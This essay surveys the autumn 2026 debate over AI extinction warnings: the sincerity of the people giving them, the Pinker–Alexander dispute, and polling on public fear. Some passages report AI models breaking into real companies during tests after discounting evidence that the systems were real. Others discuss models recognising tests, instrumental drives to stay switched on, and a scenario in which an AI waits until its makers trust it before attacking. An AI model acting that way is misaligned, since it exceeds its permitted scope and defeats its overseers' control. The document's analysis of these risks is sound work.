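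Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, made a sacrifice that is easier to measure when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that he estimated were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and he kept the shares. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

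None of this helps against the charge that believers in AI risk are a cult, because cult members are often completely sincere. Some of the people in *When Prophecy Fails* had given up jobs because they believed a flying saucer would rescue them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that such sacrifices help religious beliefs spread, because people are readier to copy a belief from someone who has given something up for it. An advocate who points to Coxon's lost shares therefore has a decent reply to Musk but hardly any to Andreessen.

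Coxon did report a kind of groupthink at Anthropic, but a different kind from the one critics usually have in mind. He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people there justify continuing to build AI.

Hubinger's case is harder to interpret because he agreed with Coxon but kept his job. People may reasonably ask how someone can believe there's a 10% chance that his industry will kill everyone and still go to work. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap, since everyone involved thinks that stopping alone would let whoever worries least take the lead.

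The reasoning is coherent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Hubinger thinks the chance of extinction is 12%, that his team's work lowers it to 11.9%, and that Anthropic would not slow down at all if he left. A tenth of a percentage point of eight billion people is eight million lives in expectation, so he'd be right to stay. But nearly anyone at an AI company could produce a calculation like this, and the figures that matter most are guesses made by a person with a large salary. Staying doesn't show that Hubinger is insincere, but it isn't evidence of sincerity in the way that Coxon's resignation is.

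### What depends on Coxon's word

If the worst version of the motive charge were true and Coxon believed nothing he wrote in his thread, people who had become more worried because they trusted him should go back to what they thought before. How much else they would have to give up depends on which of his claims others can check without relying on him.

| What Coxon claimed | What supports it apart from his word |
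|---|---|
| AI systems notice when someone is testing them | Tests that outside researchers can repeat |
| AI systems have broken into real companies during tests | The companies' own disclosures |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger's post, and years of similar statements by others |
| Competition will push companies to cut corners | Only general reasoning, since he had not seen Anthropic do it |
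| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Arguments and forecasts that many people made before he did |

A hostile investigator could settle only the first two. The third is well supported as far as it goes, but Coxon wrote of "the people building AI" as though they agreed with one another, and they don't. Yann LeCun, who has been building AI since before Coxon was born, is one of those who disagree. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatures don't measure beliefs about extinction either, since an employee could want slower automation for many reasons.

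The last claim is the one that frightened people, and it depends very little on Coxon's character. The arguments about goals, training and control were in print before he joined either company. Their strength doesn't depend on whether he was sincere, since sincere people are often wrong, or on whether DEY. planned his whole week.

The fight over smoking shows that a side's use of publicists is weak evidence about whether its claims are true. In December 1953 the American tobacco companies hired Hill & Knowlton, a leading public relations firm, to answer the research linking cigarettes to lung cancer. The American Cancer Society ran publicity campaigns too. Because both sides used publicists, anyone who wanted to know whether smoking causes cancer had to look at the studies.

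The motive charge is useful to someone who doesn't have time to check every argument and sensibly wants to start with people who have nothing to gain. But there are few such people on this subject. AI companies pay the researchers who know their systems best, donors worried about extinction fund many of the outside experts, and investors in AI back many of the people who play down the risk. A listener who discounted all of them would have hardly anyone left to help them form an opinion.

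### The security experts

The specialists Hall interviewed that week mostly discussed the break-ins rather than motives. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," said Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits. He would not predict the future, and he conceded that alignment is a much harder field than his own. But he thought that if the immediate problem is AI agents getting into systems where they don't belong, better security practice was a more achievable first step.

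Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, was less reassuring. She said that defenders developed their current methods against human attackers, who have to sleep, and that nobody built the internet to withstand constant probing by AI agents. She imagined 10,000 of them coordinating and said that "a very motivated, smart collective" will eventually find a way in. In August, OpenAI released an open letter calling for collective work on cyberdefence. Both companies signed it, along with Anthropic and about a hundred other organisations.

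Both companies also sell security services, so they would benefit if people decided that security was the answer. The standard that critics applied to Coxon would make that a reason to dismiss them. It's a poor standard, because anyone who runs a network can check what Dinaburg and Aggarwal said about networks.

They hold a middle position, accepting that something has gone wrong but not that it leads to extinction. Governments can also act on this view at once. A company can isolate its test machines properly, limit what each agent can reach and watch for unusual activity, and these measures are worth taking whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

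How far the approach can go depends on why the break-ins happened, and Anthropic changed its emphasis over the summer. In July it described its three incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment, because staff had mistakenly left test systems connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which had led them to break in once the set-up error made it possible. They had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems in front of them were real. Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

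Both explanations can be true. Isolating the test properly, in line with Dinaburg's approach, would have prevented the damage. It would not have changed how the models reasoned, which would matter the next time a test was poorly isolated. Coxon and Hubinger see that reasoning as an early warning. A sceptic can answer that reckless behaviour inside a supposed exercise is very different from wanting to kill anybody.

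Outside researchers could narrow this disagreement without trusting either side. They could put a model in an imitation network, tell it that everything there is fake, and gradually add clues that the network is real to see when it stops. The difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Coxon told Axios that models knowing when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In Anthropic's incidents, however, models that mistook a real company for part of a test behaved worse.

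## Autumn 2026: arguments over whether the warnings deserve belief

When Evan Hubinger replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation, he gave at least a one in ten chance of everybody dying within a decade, yet he still leads alignment work at Anthropic. Most people assume that someone who believed this would be frightened and would stop doing the work that caused the danger. Hubinger also put an exclamation mark after saying that AI could kill all humans, which the economist Tim Harford (2026) called "maniacally cheery" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

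Wennerberg, who complained about the same post in November, thinks the researchers are sincere and does not think the industry has bought them, but he asks why they have so much trouble convincing anyone that they mean it. He writes that if he saw a 10 to 50% chance of human extinction next year, he would be out of his mind, and so would most people. Nobody accuses members of Stop AI of insincerity. They have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to protest.

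The complaint is more serious when it is about people's work rather than their tone. Some people at AI companies understand the technology as well as anyone and put the chance of extinction above 10%, yet work on making AI more capable or help a company that does. An engineer who thought a new bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing, and kept selling tickets to cross it, would either not believe his own figure or be doing something terrible. A critic can use either conclusion, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to cross. She should ignore the figure if the engineer doesn't believe it. If he does, selling tickets reflects badly on him but gives her no reason to think the bridge is safe.

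### What a calm tone shows

Sounding calm is poor evidence of feeling calm. According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon wrote in his thread that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". Wennerberg also offers a charitable explanation, that researchers think a serious danger obliges them to keep a cool head and study it.

People also live normally with large risks. A 10% chance of dying within ten years is about 1% a year, roughly the risk of death from all causes for an American man in his late fifties. Most such men go to work, book holidays and make jokes. Buck Shlegeris's figure of 20% within a single year is closer to the risk for a man in his early nineties, although it also covered enslavement and collateral damage.

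The comparison leaves out much of what makes extinction worse than one's own death, since a man of 58 expects his children to outlive him. He also isn't causing his own ageing. So the comparison explains how someone can believe the figure and stay calm, but it doesn't excuse anybody who builds the systems.

Wennerberg's less charitable explanation is that people who predict an AI apocalypse secretly enjoy the idea. He points to the AI Futures Project, which considers a future without superintelligence unrealistic and gives it only a few short paragraphs. In the plan the group prefers, developers slow down until about 2040, and people then count down to the arrival of superintelligence with champagne. He sees this as a hope of salvation by machine, and so repeats the charge about belief.

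A storyteller has less to describe in a future where little changes, so the number of paragraphs doesn't show much. The group had also called for an industry-wide pause the day before his essay appeared. But he is right that some people who warn about superintelligence still want it built eventually, and a listener who hears only the warning may not realise that.

### Amodei agrees and keeps building

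On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but Anthropic went on developing its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for building AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that if careful people refused to build it, humanity would lose those benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology instead. Anthropic therefore pursued what he calls a "race to the top", setting out to succeed commercially while being careful so that its rivals would have to compete on safety.

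By September Amodei had decided this was not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He added that progress would "still seem fast". Coxon had suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Coxon also thought no private company should start the last stage of the race on its own authority, whereas in Amodei's plan, as paddo describes it, Anthropic sets its own pace and invites evaluators to watch. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

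In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for rules that would bind his own company. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause. To people who ask whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk, he answered that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a system, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

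That is a coherent reason for someone who fears extinction to work on AI. But if the odds depend on the builders' choices, they are responsible for those odds, and everyone else needs some way to check that the builders are choosing carefully.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, had managed two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would leave it in front, so the leader gives up less by proposing one than a company that is behind would. A better test of Amodei's sincerity is how far Anthropic slows down when its rivals don't.

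### Who can say the race would go on without them

A single engineer who says the race would go on without him is mostly right, because the company would soon hire someone about as good. But if the more than 1,100 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had all refused to work on the next model, their employers would have struggled to replace them. The excuse is weakest for Amodei. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his essay within days, so his competitors do pay attention to what he does.

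The claim that insiders have influence is strongest for safety researchers such as Hubinger, whose public agreement helped Coxon's first post reach 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Nobody outside the companies could have confirmed the warning in that way. The claim is much weaker for people in Coxon's old job, pretraining, whose work makes the models more capable. Anyone who relies on it should be able to name a decision that their presence changed.

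Many of the people giving the warnings don't need either excuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the AI companies to stop and don't work for one. Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo left the ones they worked for. A gap between what they believe and what they do can't show that any of them is insincere.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies or anything to sell. Amodei cites his own 2016 paper on AI's risks. That paper deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence, though, so it is better evidence that he worried about accidents than that he feared extinction.

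In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus wrote that Coxon's thread cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, and he criticised attempts to smear Coxon. But he did not accept the thread's forecast, and told viewers that they didn't need to worry about humanity disappearing within five years. Someone who agrees with Marcus on both points has to examine the case for extinction itself instead of arguing about character, as Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander did that autumn.

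### A challenge, three letters and a bet

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, anywhere and at any time, with money at stake. Besides objecting to Pinker's arguments, he angrily accused him of saying, or sharing posts that said, that men like Alexander feared AI because they were male and that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Rejecting their belief about AI on those grounds would be the genetic fallacy, even if the claims were accurate.

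Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later, comparing himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He wrote that formal debates reward put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He said he admired Alexander and had never called him names, but he stood by his view that most extinction scenarios were preposterous, including one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He also asked whether a bet shouldn't be about a prediction people can verify rather than which speaker an audience prefers.

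Nobody would survive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but such a bet can work if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair to both sides if the chance of doom by then is 50%. A bet like this shows that someone is willing to risk money on a forecast, but it can't settle the disagreement before the deadline.

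Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (6 October 2026) answered Pinker's arguments one by one and called his public writing on the subject dishonourable. Alexander wrote that he had wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used that taunt as the first heading of his essay of 23 November, in which he remarked that, by Alexander's odds, extinction by AI was more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

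### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker first objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, like power, that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

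Alexander answered that his argument needed only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he wrote, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point a model will pass human beings. He added that Pinker had defended the idea of general intelligence in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in other animals. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

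The comparison between models is weaker than the one between people. Each generation of models gets more data and computing power than the last, so nearly all its scores would rise together even if the skills had little to do with one another. New cars are both faster and safer than old ones, but speed and safety are still different qualities. Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on this comparison, because a machine that beats people at most things is a worry whether it has one general ability or many separate ones.

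Alexander had a stronger case against Pinker's own forecasts. In 2022 the two joined an online argument about why GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 did not. In 2023 Pinker said that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow.

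On this factual dispute, the evidence so far supports Alexander, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A machine can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but it can't learn how a new virus spreads without data that somebody has to collect. Nobody knows how much the need for such data would slow a superintelligence down, and the answer matters a great deal to any scenario in which everyone dies within months.

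### Goals and safeguards

Pinker has argued since 2018 that a machine can be clever without wanting to dominate anybody. Nick Bostrom's answer is that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. This is called *instrumental convergence* because machines with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

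*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Hollis Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards the two men points in the novelist's voice, reports that Alexander also thinks AI systems can acquire goals their designers did not intend. The summer's break-ins support both sides a little. The models did things nobody wanted while pursuing a task somebody had set, which is the kind of failure Alexander expects, but they showed no sign of the lust for power that Pinker finds implausible.

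They also disagree about what would stop such a machine. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Alexander expects people to hand over control. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the machine waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, and by the time it attacks, it has built its own factories and solar panels. Pinker's safeguard exists today, but whether it lasts depends on how much of the economy people automate.

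The argument about intelligence could settle less than it may seem to. The figures below are invented, and each step is conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

| Step | A worried reader | A sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | 90% | 50% |
| It has a goal its makers did not intend | 60% | 20% |
| It gets past every safeguard | 70% | 10% |
| It kills everyone | 70% | 20% |
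| All four | 26% | 0.2% |

If Alexander completely persuaded the sceptic on the first step, raising her estimate from 50% to 90%, her total would rise from 0.2% to about 0.4%. Almost all of the gap between the two readers comes from their views on goals, safeguards and whether a machine in control would kill everyone.

### Failed prophets and the burden of proof

Pinker's side can cite many mistaken prophets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compared figures like Hubinger's with some of their predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was close and inescapable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said the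 world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

These examples are fair in one respect, because people would have survived a third world war to record that Morgenthau was right. But he and Wells were certain, and a failed prediction counts much less against somebody who gave odds of 10%. They were also writing about war. Alexander's list of Pinker's mistakes is shorter but more relevant, since it concerns what AI would be able to do. Being right about that doesn't make Alexander right about extinction, however.

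The quarrel over records reflects a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". On this view, anyone who says that a technology has a one in four chance of killing everyone must prove it to the public, and until then people may go on assuming that it won't. Alexander puts the burden on anyone who thinks AI progress will stop at a convenient point. He accepts that it must level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

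Both demands are reasonable, and they don't conflict because they concern different claims. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which AI is heading from its speed and scale. An advocate who says that machines will outdo people within a couple of years, and that everyone will then die, has even more to explain than a sceptic who denies that machines will ever outdo people, though the sceptic now has a lot to explain too. The burden of proof should also depend on what the speaker is asking for. A law requiring outside tests needs a weaker case than a worldwide halt, since it would do much less harm if the fear turned out to be mistaken. Robbins notes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want regulation. Pinker's proposals include making developers pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander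 would limit computing power.

Harford doubts that exchanging probability estimates is a good way to begin such conversations. Even Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford is more interested in a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for testing experts' forecasts. The project uses AI forecasting systems to estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check forecasts of the smaller disasters, so Pinker and Alexander could bet on them, and the results may help people judge the forecasts of larger ones.

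The systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those figures include extinction, so their estimates for extinction alone must be lower still. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least twice as high, over a much shorter period. Nobody knows how well these systems forecast unprecedented events.

### Is the worry confined to a sect?

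If only an odd community with its own vocabulary feared AI, experts who don't know that vocabulary would presumably not be worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

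The detailed results show that only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field's summary describes this as the share who had "heard of" it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of the sample must have thought researchers should be concerned without knowing the term well. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, so even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of everyone else must have agreed too.

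But the statement was mild. A person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand could agree that researchers should be concerned about it. In the same survey, 43% said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

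Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. People who already cared about the subject may have been readier to answer. If they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share who agreed would be about 54% rather than 78%, still far too large for the view to be confined to a sect. Only 87 people reached the last third of the questions.

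Alexander cites a larger survey with similar results, a 2024 study of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers only extinction and a single decade, but a one-in-ten chance is not an unusual answer in the field.

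People who were less familiar with the ideas tended to be less worried, so Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. The link was weak (a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated), and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the warnings clearly changed people's minds. One passage extended a trend in computing power into the future, and a participant said this reasoning reminded him of Ray Kurzweil's books.

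## 2023 to late 2026: what the public thinks of the danger and of those who warn of it

Critics of AI risk talk about cults, marketing stunts and failed prophets, but Americans who reject the danger mostly give other reasons. The best evidence is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism. The statement is the sentence on extinction that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed in 2023. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 more people whether they agreed and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could count towards several.

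The most common reason was that other problems mattered more, which 36% of people said (43% of the younger half of the group and 28% of the older half). Many named climate change. AI would not cause extinction according to 23%, though some of them expected it to do other harm. It wasn't a threat yet according to 22%, one of whom couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Fewer people said that humans would always control AI (9%), mentioned its benefits (9%) or thought it couldn't do harm (5%).

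Neither "cult" nor "hype" appears in the themes or comments that Rethink Priorities published. About ten people, or 3%, compared the fear to science fiction, and one of them wrote "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". That was about the closest anyone came to criticising the people who give the warnings. One person did raise the charge about predictions, recalling a research paper they wrote in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointing out that 39 years had passed.

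This doesn't show that nobody held the critics' view. Rethink Priorities published only some of the comments, and a question about a sentence gives people little reason to discuss who signed it. The sentence also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which invited the comparison with those risks so many people made. People are often poor judges of why they believe something, and the survey is now three years old. Still, if the cult comparison had been a common reason for dismissing AI risk in 2023, a few of the 342 would probably have mentioned it.

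People might also have hidden their worry to avoid looking like cranks. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) tested this by asking 2,444 Americans for their own view and for a guess at how many others shared it. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population thought so, and the median guess was 13%. The difference could mean that some were hiding their own worry, since people who are embarrassed by an opinion may still report honestly that others hold it. They may also have overestimated how worried others were.

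### The polls of autumn 2026

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*, between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

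On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Of the respondents, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it to go faster. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

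Support for a complete stop depends on the alternatives offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These answers are closer to Dario Amodei's proposal than to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

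The public's fear also differs somewhat from the one advocates have been trying to explain. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Someone who fears terrorists using chatbots can say that AI threatens human survival without accepting Yudkowsky's arguments about machines with the wrong goals.

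### Whom people believe

Of these polls, only *Politico*'s included a direct question about the motive charge. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that their technology could kill humanity really believe it. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter gave neither answer.

That result covers only one form of the charge. A person could think company heads believe their warnings and also use them to get rules that suit them, as Andreessen and Sacks allege.

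People can also think AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, similarly wrote that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's interests. If the *Politico* and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, at least 24% of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings but have little or no trust in them. These views are consistent, and holding both may even make people more worried, because the leaders giving the warnings are also building the technology.

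People can also be worried without believing the leaders. In the *Politico* sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 13% of respondents saw one without saying that the leaders were sincere.

Advocates often cite eminent people who are frightened, and there is some evidence that this works poorly. Engagious (2026), the firm that ran the dial-test focus groups, found that its first round of messages did not make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophe. Those messages argued that people should worry because others had issued warnings. Engagious doesn't say that its participants thought the warners were fanatics or liars. The participants may just have wanted to hear the reasons for worrying.

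No national poll seems to have asked what Americans think of "doomers" or AI safety advocates, so nobody knows how many Americans would call them a cult. The *Politico* result doesn't answer this, because it was about company heads, who have a commercial motive. Protesters who chain themselves to gates are less likely to have one, but strangers may find them easier to dismiss as fanatics.

A pollster could fill this gap by asking people how much they trust each of these groups on AI risk, namely company heads, researchers who have resigned, university scientists and campaign groups. Half the sample could hear the campaigners described as "AI safety advocates" and the other half as "doomers", to measure how much the second label lowers trust. The most important answer to offer would be "never heard of them". Many people might choose it, in which case the cult comparison is mostly an argument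 among those who already follow the subject.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of the public that appears to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. The 2023 figures in the table below come from Rethink Priorities and from a YouGov poll that it discusses. The 2026 figures come from a survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine *The Argument*.

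| What people said about AI | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | April 2023 | 4% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% |
| It is somewhat or very likely to cause extinction (no date given) | Spring 2023 | 44% |
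| They are somewhat or very concerned that it will end the human race | Spring 2023 | 46% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of it (voters only) | May and June 2026 | 27% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that it could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The 2023 polls took place within a few weeks of one another, so a change of opinion can't explain why their results run from 4% to 46%. The lowest figure comes from a question that made people pick one cause, and 42% picked nuclear war. A deadline also lowers the number, because it leaves out anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity later. "Concerned" is vaguer still, because it can describe how probable a disaster seems, how terrible it would be or how anxious someone feels.

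Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the 46% of 2023 would therefore exaggerate how much opinion has changed. *Politico*'s 63% and the 27% in Jain's poll also need careful comparison, because someone who sees a one in twenty chance of everyone dying could reasonably call that a moderate risk and still think extinction unlikely.

Some people may also agree with any dramatic statement. Android Central reported a poll in which 53% of Americans thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 60% thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have said both. Many of them probably answered each question on its own, though they could have had in mind something like *AI 2027*, where AI does a great deal of good before it kills everyone.

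In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys about AI in general. Offering a middle option makes a large difference to the results. When the Pew Research Center offered one in June 2026, 37% of respondents chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% said they were more excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle option in March, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 55% said it would do more harm than good.

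Gallup asks a similar question about society but offers a middle option. In May, 9% expected more good than harm and 39% expected more harm. Without the middle option, the optimistic share is 25 points higher and the pessimistic share 16 points higher. This suggests that people in the middle lean slightly towards optimism when they have to choose, though the two questions are not identical. Even so, Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys.

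He included only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join may give badly distorted results. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Rethink Priorities and YouGov rely on volunteers, though they adjust their national estimates to reflect the makeup of the population. Their exact percentages deserve less confidence than Quinnipiac's, which come from calling random telephone numbers.

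Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The fall is consistent with warning fatigue, but people were also getting used to helpful chatbots in those two years. The rise came before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation. Those events seem to have had little effect on what people expect from AI in their own lives, since the share telling Quinnipiac that it would do them more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September.

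### Why liberals became more worried

The share of American liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The liberals' rise of 19 points probably wasn't due to chance. Even with a hypothetical sample of only 300 liberals in each YouGov survey, random variation would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points. The small difference between the two groups in 2023 could easily have been noise. Rethink Priorities also found that year that support for a pause in AI research didn't depend on people's politics.

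One possible cause is party cues, the signals politicians give about what people on their side think. Most voters have no time to study AI, so they may adopt the opinion of a leader they like or reject the opinion of one they dislike. Trump has played down the danger and opposes slowing AI development, which gives liberals a reason to take the danger seriously and conservatives a reason not to.

Conservatives didn't become less worried, although the simplest version of this theory predicts that they would. Perhaps the cue affected only Trump's opponents, or perhaps news about AI made everyone more worried while Trump's reassurance cancelled the effect among his supporters. If, hypothetically, the news had added 10 points to both groups, party cues would have added another 9 among liberals and taken away 11 among conservatives. Two readings three years apart aren't enough to tell which explanation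 is right.

The gap between the parties varies widely from question to question. The figures below come from the polls already described and three more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a 15 to 16 September survey of 1,007 likely voters.

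| Opinion | When in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June | 56% | 49% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September | 80% | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Harris and Trump voters) | September | 70% | 60% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | February and March | 77% | 53% |
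| AI is developing too fast | September | about 75% | about 50% |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | September | 4% | 40% |

The parties differ by only 7 to 10 points in the first three rows. They differ most about Trump, and by about 25 points on pace and regulation, where he has taken a side. This pattern would appear if voters were following party cues, but Republicans were suspicious of regulation long before AI became a public concern. The fourth row suggests that the parties also differ in how strongly they feel about the risk. Most Trump voters see some risk, but few Republicans call it very serious.

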